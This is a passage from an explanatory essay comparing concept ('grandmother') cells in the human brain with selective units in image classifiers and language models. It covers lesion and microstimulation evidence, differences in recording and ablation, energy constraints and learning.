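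Strokes and injuries are crude, so if the neurons for your grandmother sit among those for your other relatives, the damage will destroy them all. Thomas and French reply that neurons with similar roles cluster together, and that early Alzheimer's disease should sometimes destroy one cluster. That would be persuasive in the visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons do have similar preferences. It is less persuasive in the medial temporal lobe, where Kubska and Kamiński describe the layout as diffuse. Someone who lost the neurons for one former colleague, out of thousands of acquaintances, might also never notice.

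### Switching neurons on

Stimulation instead tests whether activity is sufficient to produce an effect. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old patient with electrodes over a region that responds to faces. When current passed through the electrodes, the patient saw faces superimposed on whatever was in view. Stimulating the face units of Topo-Omni had much the same effect.

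Mehrer and his co-authors tried to influence what two macaques saw by stimulating the inferior temporal cortex. They generated series of seven pictures that changed gradually in a way that suited the neurons near one electrode. A monkey saw a picture, with or without stimulation, and chose which end of the series it resembled more. The researchers used a neural network to predict which combinations of electrode and pictures would work best.

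In the first experiment, the current did not significantly push either monkey's choices in the intended direction overall, though sites with larger predicted effects tended to have larger real ones (correlations of 0.58 and 0.53). In the second experiment, with one monkey, the average shift was significant, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67, p = 0.043), but predicted and real effects were now barely correlated (0.09).

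These effects are modest, and they concern patches of cortex, since an electrode excites many neurons around its tip. The researchers also did not choose the sites for their response to faces. The experiment supports the idea that activity in this region influences what a monkey reports seeing, but it can't distinguish a localist code from a distributed one. Monkeys may also be the wrong animals for testing concept cells, since Kubska and Kamiński note that nobody had yet found such cells in any species other than humans.

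### Where networks and brains differ

Some of the differences are practical:

| | Artificial network | Human medial temporal lobe |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can record | Every unit | About 47 signals per session, from a region with about a billion neurons |
| What they can show it | Hundreds of thousands of images | About 90 pictures in half an hour |
| How they can remove a unit | Exactly and reversibly | Not at all for a chosen neuron; they rely on surgery and disease |
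| What happens afterwards | The weights stay fixed unless someone retrains the network | The brain goes on learning |

The small number of pictures may make neurons in the brain look more selective than they are. A neuron that responded to 1% of everything a patient knew, perhaps 100 things, would have a 45% chance of not responding to any of 80 unrelated pictures. Similarly, AlexNet's butterfly unit looked much more selective in its top 60 images than in the full set. AlexNet's units failed strict tests that the Aniston neuron would probably fail too, if anyone could run them on a patient.

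One artificial unit can also correspond to many neurons in a brain. Each filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 operates at 14 × 14 = 196 positions, and ablating it silences it at all of them. A brain cannot copy one neuron's connections across the visual field, so it would need something like 196 separate neurons for the same job. Removing one filter is therefore more like Akakhievitch's operation, in which the surgeon removes every copy of a cell, than like killing one neuron. The same is true of a neuron in a language model, which operates at every word of the text. If removing such a unit has little effect, this is stronger evidence against a dedicated code than if losing one brain cell had little effect, though a different unit could still serve as a spare.

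Designers also give a classifier a localist output layer, with one unit for each class. The brain has no neuron assigned by design to the answer "grandmother", and saying the word takes many muscles. Localist outputs seem to discourage localist hidden units, so the absence of such units from image classifiers is poor evidence that brains lack them.

The labels also define in advance what counts as one thing. ImageNet has a class for monarch butterflies, so researchers can test whether a unit responds only to monarchs. There is no such list for the brain, so neuroscientists have to decide what counts as a single concept. That problem barely arises in a classifier with 1,000 fixed classes, but it does arise in language models, where a researcher has to decide whether New York and New York City are one entity or two.

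Brains and networks also work under different constraints. Plaut and McClelland list several features of real neurons that standard models leave out, including separate populations of excitatory and inhibitory cells, the shape of a neuron's branches and the energy it uses. Energy may matter most here, because Magyar and Collins cite calculations in which neurons use the least energy to transmit information when each responds only a few per cent of the time. An ordinary network has no comparable penalty for activating a unit, so a distributed code in a network is no reason to expect one in the brain.

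Learning makes the effects of lesions harder to interpret in both brains and artificial networks. VGG-19 recovered from ablation when Meyes and colleagues retrained it, and a patient tested months after a stroke has had time to relearn in a similar way. Unlike a network whose training has ended, a living brain keeps changing, and even a single neuron's preferences can change quickly. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment in which Ison and colleagues found neurons in patients that responded to one person, then showed the patients edited photographs of that person at an unrelated landmark. After several viewings, the neurons responded to the landmark as well.

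Despite these differences, the same reasoning about lesions applies to brains and artificial networks. A selective neuron may be unnecessary, and losing one of several copies proves little. The superposition argument also applies to the brain, at least to the medial temporal lobe. Remembering that you met a friend in a café means linking the friend to the café without confusing either with similar people and places, and Quian Quiroga and his co-authors argue that sparse codes let such links form quickly and keep them separate.

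Findings about particular neurons transfer less well. Concept cells and the entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B both respond to a name in several forms, and both sometimes respond to two entities. But the Aniston neuron responded to two people from the same television series, whereas entities in Qwen2.5-7B probably share a neuron because their names end in the same word.
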